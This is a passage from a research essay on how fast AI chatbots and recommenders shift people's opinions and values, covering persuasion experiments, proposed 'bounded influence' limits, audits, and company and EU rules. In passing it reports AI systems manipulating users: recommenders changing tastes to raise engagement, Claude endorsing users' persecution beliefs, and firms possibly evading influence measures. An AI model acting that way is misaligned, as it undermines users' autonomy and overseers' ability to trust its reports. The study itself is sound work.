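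Researchers disagree about how much it helps to tailor arguments to the individual. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues arranged short online debates against either a person or GPT-4 (*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, 2024; later published as *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*). In the published version, 900 people debated for about ten minutes each. When GPT-4 knew a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political party, the odds that the opponent would move towards its view were 81 per cent higher than in debates between people. That would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 64 per cent. Without the personal facts, GPT-4 had no statistically significant advantage over people. The researchers did not check whether the changes in opinion lasted.

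Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Their result on tailoring fits the British experiments better than it fits the debates. Their result on interaction conflicts with the British experiments, but those had a sample of 77,000, which can reveal differences that a smaller study would miss.

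### Voting intentions

People's preference for a candidate may be harder to change than their view on rail fares. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested this in three national elections. In the American experiment, about 2,300 people talked for roughly eight minutes with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to a summary of the paper, these conversations shifted candidate preference by about 2.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 10 points in Canada and in Poland. Removing facts and evidence from the chatbot's arguments cut the effect by more than half in Canada and by 78 per cent in Poland.

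Some votes would probably have changed too. Talking to the pro-Harris chatbot made Americans 2.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her, and talking to the pro-Trump chatbot made them 1.4 points more likely to say they would vote for him. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of ordinary political advertising at under one point. They also point out that voters outside an experiment can ignore a chatbot and will hear from the other side. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so a chatbot that hides its purpose might have a larger or smaller effect.

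The American shift was probably smaller because most voters already had strong opinions of both candidates. If familiarity and loyalty make opinions this hard to change, they should make values even harder to change, since many people have held theirs for decades.

Lin and colleagues questioned the Americans again about six weeks later. People whose preference had moved during the conversation had kept about a third of their shift. But comparing everyone who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot with everyone who had talked to the pro-Trump one gave a remaining effect of about a quarter of the original, which was too small to distinguish from zero with that many participants. Some of the effect on candidate preference probably lasted, but the evidence is weaker than the usual summary, "a third remained", implies.

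### Opinions picked up while writing

An AI system can also influence people without arguing with them. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. They were twice as likely as people without it to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, and more likely to hold that side's view afterwards.

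In a 2026 paper, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested biased AI autocomplete on about 2,500 more people. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting by felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that people moved about half a point towards the assistant's view on a scale from 1 to 5, even when they rejected its wording. Most didn't notice the bias or the change in their own views, and warnings made no real difference. The survey came right after the writing, so how long the effect lasted is unknown.

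Someone who cares about the method of influence should find this more troubling than the debates, because a person who accepts a suggested ending to her sentence may not realise that anyone is trying to persuade her. A participant in a debate hears the claims and can dispute them. Rahman and colleagues mention a possible explanation from psychology, which is that people partly work out what they think by observing what they do. A student who has just written that felons should vote may conclude that this is her opinion.

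### Moral judgements and values

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* describes an experiment that comes closer to measuring values. In Hong Kong, 53 participants, mostly of student age, used a 9-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings. For four other acts, they talked about neutral subjects instead.

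| What the chatbot did | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed for a stricter judgement | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Pushed for a more lenient judgement | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Talked about something else | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Unlike the political shifts, these changes lasted and may have grown. Participants also found the manipulative chatbot no less likeable than the neutral one. But the results for stricter judgements come from only 26 people, those who had rated at least one act below the midpoint. The chatbot also pushed every rating that wasn't exactly at the midpoint towards the middle of the scale, and extreme answers tend to drift that way anyway when people answer a second time. The researchers report that their checks ruled out this explanation, but a larger experiment that also pushed some high ratings up and some low ones down would be more convincing.

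People can also change their verdict on a nepotistic manager without changing their values. Someone who came to care more about fairness should judge many acts differently, and perhaps act differently too. Here, the influence on how wrong people thought an act was did not even reliably carry over to how severely they thought someone should be punished for it.

Rahman and colleagues measured people's values with Schwartz's questionnaire and found a shift that had almost disappeared by the next task. Most of the shift came from people placing more emphasis on achievement and power. The values of people who liked or trusted the chatbot more did not shift more, so users' impressions of an assistant are a poor guide to its influence on them.

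The shift may have faded because nobody was trying to produce it. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments in which psychologists tried to change people's values, for instance by asking them to write down why a particular value matters. The effects were small to medium, and those of one 30-minute session were still detectable four weeks later. An AI that deliberately targeted values might therefore shift them more than a neutral one would, but none of the experiments described here tested that over months.

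### Weeks and months of use

Small influences from habitual AI use could add up. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report a study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to an AI for five minutes a day over 28 days, or only about two hours and twenty minutes in total. Some talked about personal matters, some about impersonal ones and some about whatever they liked. When the conversations turned personal, people became more inclined to discuss personal issues with an AI and less inclined to discuss them with other people.

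In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues asked participants whether they would rather describe an emotional experience to a person or to an AI, then randomly assigned them a partner. Those who had wanted a person but got an AI also became more willing to choose an AI next time, even though they did not find it better than human support.

This is a change in preference, but not necessarily in values. A woman may start taking her worries to an assistant because it is available at two in the morning, and still care about her friends as much as before. But if she stops confiding in them, the friendships may weaken, and eventually she may care about them less. In an earlier paper from the same 28-day trial, Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025) found that heavier users ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused some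 of the heavy use.

Other long studies have measured different outcomes. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to a companion chatbot or to word games for 21 days, then measured their self-esteem, loneliness and social life, but not their values. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people talked to a chatbot once a week for a month, and researchers tracked how they saw the chatbot. If values normally change over years, a month is unlikely to reveal much about them anyway.

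*Who's in Charge?* examines 1.5 million real-world conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could distort the user's values, actions or picture of reality. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. In some of these, Claude endorsed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them, passed final judgement on a partner or relative, or wrote entire personal messages that users then seem to have sent unchanged. The rate was much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

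At a rate of one in a thousand, an assistant that held 100 million conversations a day could have up to 100,000 such conversations daily. The problem also became more common over time, and users rated these conversations higher than others. A company that trains its assistant to earn good ratings could therefore make the problem worse without meaning to, as in the example of the woman whose assistant weakened her friendships. The analysis identifies conversations that could do harm, but it does not follow the users to find out whether their values changed.

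### From one conversation to a year

The experiments on policy and voting can be used to calculate roughly how fast AI changed people's views. The table uses GPT-4o for the British results because Hackenburg and colleagues followed up a month later with people who had talked to it.

| | GPT-4o on British policies | Chatbots on the 2024 US election |
|---|---|---|
| Length of conversation | about 9 minutes | about 8 minutes |
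| Shift straight afterwards | about 9 points | about 2.9 points |
| Share of the shift remaining | 36 to 42% after a month | 26 to 34% after six weeks |
| Points remaining | 3.2 to 3.8 | 0.7 to 1.0 |

GPT-4o therefore moved people about a point a minute while they were talking, but only three or four points over the month. These effects can't simply be multiplied to estimate the shift from a year of use, because one such conversation a day would add up to more than 3,000 points on a 100-point scale. Even counting only the points that remain after a month, the total would be well over 1,000.

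Part of the error is overlooking that each shift fades. Shifts also get smaller as people come to agree with the AI, because they have less room to move and have already heard its best arguments. The most persuasive setup would move people who initially disagreed by about 26 points, compared with 16 for participants in general. People also hear opposing messages from friends, newspapers and other chatbots. Few users discuss the same issue with an assistant every day, or use one that is trying to persuade them.

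Suppose a woman starts at 50 on some issue and talks once a month with a chatbot that argues for a position at 100. Each conversation closes 18 per cent of the remaining distance, so the first moves her 9 points. Between conversations, 60 per cent of her total shift fades. She is about 12 points above her starting position after the second conversation, 13 after the third, and never much higher. Just before each new conversation, she is only about 5 points above where she started. Twelve conversations therefore move her far less than twelve times as far as one, and if she stopped, she would soon be back near 50.

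That example assumes that the effect fades at a steady rate, but the longest follow-up suggests otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people from the contest with human persuaders again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had almost vanished. If people kept only 40 per cent of the remaining shift each month, about 1 per cent would be left after five months and almost nothing after ten, but about 14 per cent of the AI's effect was left. Most of the effect seems to disappear quickly, while a small part lasts.

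Small lasting shifts could add up. If 14 per cent of each 9-point shift were permanent, twelve conversations in a year would add about 15 points, ignoring saturation and opposing messages. So the same evidence fits both a woman who stays near 50 and one who moves a long way in a few years. Only an experiment with repeated conversations could show which is right, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that this still needs testing. The result could also be different for values.

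### Small shifts in one direction

Even if AI moves each person only slightly, the total effect depends on whether it moves them all in the same direction. Suppose a billion users' positions on some question form a bell curve around 50, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If those above 50 would vote yes in a referendum and those below would vote no, the two sides are equal.

Suppose AI moves everyone up by one point. Nobody would notice the change, but about 20 million people would switch from no to yes, and yes would win by about 40 million votes. Suppose instead that AI moves a random half of the users up by 10 points and the other half down by 10. About 96 million people would switch in each direction, and the referendum would still be tied.

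Which case is worse depends on why one objects to rapid change. Someone who thinks it harms the person who changes should worry more about the second case, where everybody moves ten times as far, while someone concerned about a whole society's values, or about who controls AI, should worry more about the first. The second case could also harm society, because large shifts that cancel out on average still spread people apart. The number of users above 90 would rise from about 23 million to 37 million.

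Real influence probably combines both cases. Two rival campaigns with equally good chatbots would largely cancel each other out. But Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies supplying the chatbots could tilt such contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A tilt doesn't need to be deliberate, either. Rahman and colleagues cite many studies in which commercial models express the values of Western, educated and wealthy populations, even when researchers translate or reword the questions.

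People can move in the same direction without homogenisation, which means becoming more alike. If everyone moves up a point, the differences between them stay the same. In Rahman and colleagues' study, participants moved in a shared direction but did not become detectably more alike. The advice they wrote did not converge either. It picked up words and ideas from each participant's own conversations, which differed.

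There is stronger evidence that AI makes people's writing more alike than that it makes their values more alike. Rahman and colleagues cite one study in which stories written using ideas from AI resembled one another more than stories written without them, and another in which AI suggestions shifted non-Western users' writing towards Western conventions. Opinions may also converge if people on both sides of an issue use the same writing assistant and all move towards the view in its suggestions. But similar writing is weak evidence of similar values, because people can write in the same style while caring about very different things.

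### A trial of AI against other influences

None of this shows whether AI changes values faster than television, friends or school. Advertising is a weak baseline, since most people see an advertisement for thirty seconds and try to ignore it. A fair comparison would give the other influences as much time and attention as the AI gets.

Researchers could recruit 8,000 adults and randomly divide them into five groups for two years. One group would spend three hours a week discussing work, family and money with an AI assistant. Another would discuss the same subjects with friends, a third would watch and read about those subjects, and a fourth would take an evening class. The last group would carry on as usual. With 1,600 people in each group, they would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between any two groups.

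Everyone would fill in Schwartz's questionnaire at the start, every six months, and a year after the activities ended. The group that carried on as usual would be the baseline. The researchers would need to compare both the average shift in each group and how far individuals moved, since opposite shifts would cancel out in the average. They would also have to pay the other four groups to use AI only for practical tasks, since many participants would otherwise ask it for personal advice.

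Assigning equal hours to each activity would show which one influences people most per hour, but people do not spend equal time on them. A second version of the trial could let participants spend as much time as they liked on their assigned activity. If an hour with AI changed people half as much as an hour with friends, but they spent four times as long with AI, AI would still change them faster.

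An evening class is a poor substitute for childhood schooling, so children would need a separate study. In many countries, children born just before a cut-off date start school a year earlier than those born just after it, though they are almost the same age. Comparing these two groups would show how much a year of school changes values. If randomly chosen schools introduced an AI assistant a year before others, researchers could measure how much a year with the assistant changes pupils' values and compare that with the effect of a year of school.

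Suppose that after two years the adults who talked to AI had moved 0.2 scale points from the baseline and those who talked to friends had moved 0.1. AI would have changed values twice as fast. But if a year later the AI group had fallen back to 0.05 while the friends group was still at 0.1, talking to friends would have had the larger lasting effect.

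## Whether a limit can be defined, measured and built into a system

Researchers running a two-year trial can compare people who talked to an AI assistant with similar people who did not. An assistant that limited its own influence would have to estimate its effect on each user, week by week, without being able to observe how that user would have changed without it.

Kanwal and Tran have proposed the most explicit limit of this kind, "bounded influence", which would restrict both how far and how quickly a system may shift someone's preferences.

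### What the proposed limit caps

Designers would first choose a baseline policy, meaning a way of behaving with which to compare the system's own. It might be an assistant that intervenes as little as possible, or, for a tutoring system, a human tutor. They would then compare the preferences a user could be expected to have under each policy. If θ(t) stands for all her preferences at time t, from passing wants to values, the divergence is:

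Δ(t) = distance between the expected θ(t) with the system and the expected θ(t) under the baseline policy

The limit has two parts, a cumulative budget B and a per-step cap δmax:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δmax at every step t

Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit speed. As written, it limits how far the user may be from the baseline at any moment, so a system could use up the whole allowance in its first step. A true rate limit would cap the increase in divergence between one step and the next:

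Δ(t+1) − Δ(t) ≤ r

Suppose each step is a week. A slow assistant adds 0.01 to the divergence every week, while a fast assistant adds 0.09 in the first week and nothing afterwards.

| Rule | Slow assistant | Fast assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step cap of 0.1 | Reaches the cap in week 10 | Never reaches the cap |
| Cumulative budget of 1 | Exceeds it in week 14, at 1.05 | Exceeds it in week 12, at 1.08 |
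| Rate limit of 0.01 a week | Never breaks it, and diverges by 0.52 in a year | Breaks it in week 1 |

The per-step cap stops the slow assistant and allows the fast one, which is the opposite of what someone who objects to speed would want. The rate limit does the reverse, so it permits the slow manipulation that worries people who care about method. Preventing both would require a rate limit and a cap on distance.

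The budget also counts a shift again in every week that the shift lasts. If an assistant moved someone by 0.02 in the first week and never influenced her again, the running total would still exceed a budget of 1 in week 51. The assistant could prevent this only by moving her back. An ordinary influence budget would cap the total shift and count the 0.02 once.

The measure seems to need two more changes. First, a rate limit has to track the direction of the gap as well as its size. If a woman's concern for her career is 0.05 above the baseline one week and 0.05 below it the next, she has moved by 0.1 relative to the baseline, but the divergence is 0.05 both times. Second, the measure has to count shifts that cancel out on average. If an assistant is equally likely to push her up by 0.3 or down by 0.3, her expected preferences do not move. Averaging the distances, instead of measuring the distance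 between the averages, would capture these shifts.

These are faults in what Kanwal and Tran present as a sketch. They leave the baseline, the measure of distance, B and δmax for later research, so nobody can yet say whether 0.1 is a large shift. They suggest that when preferences are hidden, designers could compare what people would choose in a fixed situation, which would at least give the number a plain meaning. A divergence of 0.1 might then mean that, of every 100 users choosing between a promotion and staying near their parents, 10 more would take the promotion than under the baseline.

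### Penalising shifts in recommender systems

The idea has a longer history in recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos people see. A recommender that plans ahead to maximise clicks has an incentive to change its users' tastes, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to remove this incentive in a simulation.

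They first trained a model on past users' choices to predict how preferences would develop under a new recommender. Then they picked two "safe" standards: the preferences a user started with and those she would have developed if the recommendations had been random. Finally, they trained a recommender to choose items that would score well by both standards and by her current preferences. The table gives the average scores.

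| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender that planned ahead satisfied the preferences its users had developed, but showed them things they would not have wanted before. The penalty largely prevented this but cut engagement by about 30 per cent, a loss few companies would accept voluntarily.

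The researchers trained the recommender to raise the scores in the last two columns, so the higher scores there are not surprising. It is more encouraging that a recommender trained only on simulated users, built from past choices, did almost as well, with a total of 15.52 against 16.05. But the same user model overestimated the total for the recommender that had no penalty, putting it at 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. An auditor using these estimates would have ranked the systems correctly but badly underestimated how far the worst one had led its users astray.

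The users who supplied the "true" scores were simulated too, in a setting the researchers designed to reward shifts in preferences. The preferences were about what to click on next, which is very different from what gives someone's life purpose.

### Why asking every version of the user leads to inaction

Carroll and colleagues state the problem more generally in a 2024 paper. Engineers often model a decision problem as a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions, how actions change the state, and a fixed reward for each result. Carroll and colleagues let the reward change too, because an action can alter how the person judges everything that follows. They define influence as any departure from how her judgements would have developed if the system had done nothing.

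One of the eight aims they compared forbids all such influence. It is equivalent to bounded influence with the permitted divergence set at zero, and in most of their examples it left the system nothing to do. Kanwal and Tran's limit allows some divergence.

Another aim allows influence as long as every version of the user considers the result at least as good as inaction. Among the policies that pass this test, the system picks one that it could not improve for one version without making it worse for another. This could permit welcome changes without deciding which values are right, but any single version can veto a policy, and inaction always passes because it is compared with itself.

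Suppose an assistant could help a woman prepare for a job interview in another city. She rates this help at +5 now, compared with no help, and would rate it at +8 once she had settled into the job. If she might instead have become someone devoted to her home town, and that person would rate the help at −2, the assistant must stay silent. Even some versions of a person that only manipulation could produce have a veto. In the example of Bob, whom an AI could turn into a conspiracy theorist, the conspiracy theorist might rate accurate medical advice as worse than silence. He could then block that advice for the ordinary Bob, who may never become him.

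Designers could instead stop a system from planning far ahead, so that it cannot influence people in ways that take many steps. In the recommender simulation, the system that looked only one step ahead shifted users less than the unpenalised one that planned. But Carroll and colleagues point out that a short-sighted system may recommend clickbait, which gets an immediate click but reduces trust later.

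### What researchers have built since

Later work has mostly put the penalty into mathematical models of social networks. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) describes a recommender that is rewarded for engagement and penalised for polarising its users and for moving their opinions away from a baseline. If the designer gives engagement too much weight, opinions are no longer guaranteed to settle. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) adds that there may then be no best recommendation. So the penalty has to be large enough relative to the reward, and a small one may achieve little. The March model assumes that the recommender knows everyone's opinions and friendships, and that the friendships never change.

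Chatbots are further behind. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, most of them at Google, write in *Long-term Measurements* (2026) that current reinforcement learning for language models considers people's immediate preferences and does not penalise their deterioration over time. They propose turning long-run measurements of users into constraints or feedback for training, but the measurements would have to come first.

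### Choosing the baseline

A baseline in which the assistant does nothing makes sense if the worry is manipulation, but it works badly for someone like a gambling addict. If his gambling would have got worse every month without help, an assistant that helped him stop would move him further from the baseline every month, until the cap required it to stop helping. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this problem and accept that intervention may be necessary where people's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence. Someone then has to decide which paths are harmful, so the limit is no longer neutral about the direction of change.

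Social media offers a simpler baseline. In *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023), Cen, Mądry and Shah propose comparing each user's feed with what she would see without filtering, such as posts from the accounts she follows in chronological order. The platform could still personalise her feed, but the content would have to be similar enough to the baseline to lead to similar decisions. They acknowledge that if she follows conspiracy theorists, her baseline will contain conspiracy theories too. A chatbot has no chronological feed, so the nearest equivalent may be the answer the same model would give without any memory of the user, though that answer can also be slanted.

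A company could estimate the baseline by experiment. It might give a random 1 per cent of its users a plain version of the assistant, then survey them and a similar group of ordinary users about their values a year later. With 100,000 replies from each group, it would have a good chance of detecting an average difference of just over a hundredth of a standard deviation. But it could not tell how the assistant had affected any one person. Many people given the plain version would also use a competitor's assistant.

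Simulating each user's life without AI would be cheaper, but at present it would be unwise. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) reports that simulated users' values stayed fairly steady over a series of conversations. Even with the least steady model, only 6.4 per cent of the simulated people drifted by the stricter test, which is similar to the stability of real adults. But the simulated society lacked much of the moderate middle that surveys find in real populations, so a baseline built this way could be wrong from the start and stay wrong.

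### Measuring values and their speed

A woman who works late every night may love her job, or she may be paying for her mother's care home. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, and she might never tell the assistant why she does it.

*Who's in Charge?*, the large study of Claude conversations, shows how little of this appears in transcripts. In about 1 in 2,000 conversations, the researchers found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs, and in about 1 in 5,500, signs that they had acted against their own values. They detected no cases of users' value judgements becoming distorted. They do not find this reassuring, because people's values are seldom visible in a chat, and someone who later regrets taking the AI's advice may never come back to say so.

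Psychologists can use a language model to estimate a person's questionnaire scores from what she writes. Mitchell and colleagues regard such estimates as weak approximations that hold only in particular contexts. A person may have feelings she never mentions, and existing measures are biased towards Western populations. Kanwal and Tran stress that eliciting preferences helps to form them, so giving her a weekly questionnaire about work and family instead could change how she ranks the two.

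Speed is harder to measure than distance. Suppose each weekly estimate of a user's values has a typical error of 0.05. The difference between two such estimates then has a typical error of about 0.07, seven times the weekly rate limit of 0.01 in the earlier example. The slow assistant's effect would be undetectable from one week to the next, but over half a year it would add up to 0.26, which is easy to detect. A regulator could therefore enforce a limit of 0.26 per half-year much more easily than one of 0.01 a week. This may be a practical reason to cap distance, even for someone who cares about speed, although an assistant could then use the whole allowance in a single evening.

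A system that limits pace also has to track time. Mitchell and colleagues compare a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation with another who mentions them once a week for ten weeks. The amount of text could be the same, but the weekly pattern may be more serious. Language models are poor at judging how much time has passed, even when they have the dates, so ordinary software would have to keep the record. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using methods from the study of dynamic systems to calculate how fast a user's behaviour is changing and detect sudden shifts. They would use these as warnings that trigger safeguards, which fits the view that speed is a reason to investigate.

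A good measure might stop working once a company has to keep the measured shift low, because the company then has a reason to cause shifts that the measure misses. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (2020) raises a similar concern that a platform could describe its content to an auditor in a way that makes the regulation ineffective.

### Monitoring without spying

To limit its effect on someone's values over a year, an assistant would need a year-long record of those values. The record might include her religion, her politics and her doubts about her marriage. A manipulator would want this record because it would show which of her commitments had begun to weaken.

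Privacy rules already restrict research on the subject, and *Who's in Charge?* could analyse only single conversations as a result. Mitchell and colleagues recommend techniques such as local differential privacy, in which a user's device adds random noise to her data before sending it. The noise nearly cancels out over a million users, so the average is still useful, but each individual's data is hidden by design. This would suit a limit on how far an assistant shifts its users' values on average. A limit on its effect on each user would have to run on her own device, with the record under her control.

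Auditors could also examine the system instead of its users. Cen and colleagues designed an audit that only needs to observe what a platform's algorithm produces from given inputs, and *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* recommends using hypothetical users as the inputs. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) extends such comparisons over time and would remove both the users' identities and the meaning of the data. To audit a chatbot, an auditor might invent a thousand users who complain about their friends and a thousand who praise them, then compare the chatbot's replies over fifty conversations. This approach protects privacy much better, but it measures influences that could change people's values, and nobody knows how much change a given amount of influence produces.

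Kanwal and Tran propose matching the requirements to a system's influence, which seems right, because a spelling checker should not have to record anyone's values to prove that it is harmless.

### Several assistants and one person

Kanwal and Tran discuss one system with many users, but many people use several systems. If the limit is 0.01 a week and five assistants each shift a woman's values by that much in the same direction, each assistant complies, but together they shift her values at five times the limit.

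Measuring each system's influence by what would happen without it can also miss the influence altogether. Suppose the five assistants all recommend the same ambitious way of life, and any one of them would have persuaded her. If one company withdrew its assistant, she would still adopt that way of life. Each company's measured influence would therefore be zero, even though she would not have changed without AI. Regulators would need a baseline that excludes all the systems, and then a rule for dividing the allowance among companies. The companies would also have to share information about her, which would make the privacy problem worse.

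### Users who ask to be changed

Someone who asks an assistant to help her give up smoking, lose a prejudice or learn to love music is asking it to move her away from the baseline. Such requests seem to warrant an exemption, and Kanwal and Tran's framework could provide one by treating the change she requested as the baseline. The limit would then restrict departures from her plan. But a company could encourage users to request changes that suited it, and users' protection would depend mostly on their consent rather than on the limit on pace.

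Requests can also conflict. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. She may have changed her mind, or the assistant may have eased the health worries that led to her first request. The mathematical model in their 2024 paper does not help much here, because it lets people rate outcomes but not directly rate a change from one set of preferences to another.

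Kanwal and Tran add a separate requirement that people endorse the path they took when they look back at the end. This would allow the smoker's assistant to continue, but it would also allow an assistant that gradually taught its users to be pleased with whatever it had done.

### Designs that slow people down without capping change

Designers could make it easier for people to notice and reconsider changes in their values without capping the amount of change. Notices, pauses and opposing arguments require less information than a cap (see the table). A cap that users set for themselves requires just as much information as any other if the system has to enforce it.

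| Design | What the system has to know | Effect on someone whom a good argument changes in an afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of drift | Her values now and earlier, or how its own behaviour has changed | She can go over what changed her |
| Pause | How long she has been talking | She finishes the argument later |
| Opposing arguments | Which question is at issue | She hears the other side and may keep her new view |
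| Limit she sets herself | Her values, a baseline and her chosen limit | It depends on her setting |

A notice about changes in the assistant, rather than in the user's values, would avoid the problems of measuring those values. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chatted with an AI for ten minutes and rated it on six traits. Some of them saw a diagram, based on activity inside the model, that changed during the conversation and signalled when the chatbot's behaviour was drifting. According to the title, this kind of display helped users judge the drift. With such a signal, the woman whose assistant grew warmer whenever she criticised her friends would have known what it was doing and could have worked out how it had affected her. It is less certain that she would have acted on the signal, since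 warnings did not protect people from biased writing assistants.

Pauses are the easiest limit to build because they require only a clock. They help when an assistant is rushing someone, and they give short-lived effects time to fade before the person makes a decision. Someone who had finished thinking could skip an optional pause but would have to wait out a compulsory one, as with legal waiting periods. Neither kind would do much about an assistant that shifts a person's values slightly every evening for years, unless the pause were long enough for the person to notice what life was like without the assistant.

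Opposing arguments are better suited to beliefs and policies than to values. An assistant could remind a woman who is about to accept a distant job that in January she wanted to live near her parents, and ask what has changed. If it did this every time her priorities changed, it would be pulling her back towards its old estimate of her values, as the assistants in the Tomašev model do. It would also have to choose which questions call for opposing arguments, since few people would want it to present the case for slavery to everyone who had just read Heyrick's argument for abolition.

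The theory is most developed for limits that users set themselves. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to protect their opinions. Each opinion is a number from −1 to 1. When a user clicks, her new opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion, her current opinion and the recommended item. When she doesn't click, her opinion drifts back towards the original.

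Suppose the first two weights are 0.3 each and the item's weight is 0.4. A user who starts at −1, firmly against some proposal, and always clicks on articles at +1 moves to −0.2 after one article, to 0.04 after two, and eventually to about 0.14, where she settles. If she then stops clicking, she returns to about −0.43 after one step and −0.71 after two. Under one policy that Mollabagher and Naghizadeh study, she sets a tolerance for drift, checks her opinion at regular intervals, and clicks less in the next period whenever she has drifted too far. This keeps her within the tolerance in the long run. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) studies similar users who also influence one another.

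Her tolerance limits how far her opinion moves, and in this example one article could take her well past a tolerance of 0.2 before she checked. The model also assumes that she knows her original opinion and would always move back towards it if left alone. A person persuaded for good reasons would count as having drifted. Still, the user decides how much drift is too much, and the platform needs no information about her values.

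An assistant could offer the same choice, but people who underestimate how much they will change might set the limit too low, so they would need to be able to raise it. If a woman set a limit in January and asked to remove it in March, her request might come from careful thought or from the assistant's influence over those two months. The system could require her to spend a month without the assistant and then confirm the request before it removed the limit. Her confirmation would not prove which explanation was right, but she would have had a month away from the assistant's influence.

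## Who could set a limit, and what existing rules restrict

A user can limit how much her AI assistant changes her only if its maker offers such a setting or a law requires one. AI companies and the European Union have written rules that restrict manipulation by AI. Some of these rules also address influence on a large scale, but none limits how fast an AI system may change what people care about.

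### What companies forbid their own systems to do

Anthropic trains its assistant, Claude, on *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Claude should behave. It lets Claude change people's minds with evidence, good arguments, and accurate and relevant appeals to emotion, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. One warning sign of manipulation is that Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, or would expect them to be upset if they found out. The assistant that asked the father about his savings would pass this test even though he changed in an afternoon, while the one that weakened the woman's friendships over eight years would fail it if it knew what it was doing.

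Anthropic also considers scale, because Claude talks with so many people that nudging them all towards its own views could change society far more than one person doing the same. By default, therefore, Claude gives balanced information on political questions and keeps its opinions on issues such as abortion to itself. The closest thing to a rule about speed is a ban on "creating false urgency", which protects people's time to think but does not require them to take it. Anthropic wrote the document for its general-access models, and some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

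A ban on AI openly giving political advice would cover very little of what people discuss with it. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on a sample of 250,000 conversations from one week. In about 0.01 per cent of American conversations, people asked Claude whom or what to vote for, while 5.75 per cent touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If Claude shifts political views, it probably does so mostly through its answers to ordinary questions. Anthropic's election safeguards check those answers for bias and look for misuse, but neither check measures whether users' views have changed.

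In its equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models for large-scale manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI revised the document in October 2026 but left these red lines unchanged. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists human agency among the new version's values, meaning people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

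Under the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, an assistant may ask a user whether he will regret sending an angry email, but may not treat its guess about his later view as a decision he has already made. OpenAI thinks a model that privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency. A model that privately decided how fast its users should change their minds would seem to do the same. The passages therefore suggest that a limit on pace would have to come from somebody entitled to set it, and that users would have to know about it.

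Google DeepMind's framework instead names dangerous capabilities that call for extra precautions. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the framework's definition of harmful manipulation, which covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations. "Substantially" refers to the size of the change, and the definition gives no period over which to measure it. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, still lists the risk under misuse, so it may not cover an assistant that shifts its users' values without anyone intending it. Google DeepMind (2026) calls this part of the framework exploratory, and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, criticises the company for relying on its own judgement with little external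 accountability.

### What European law forbids

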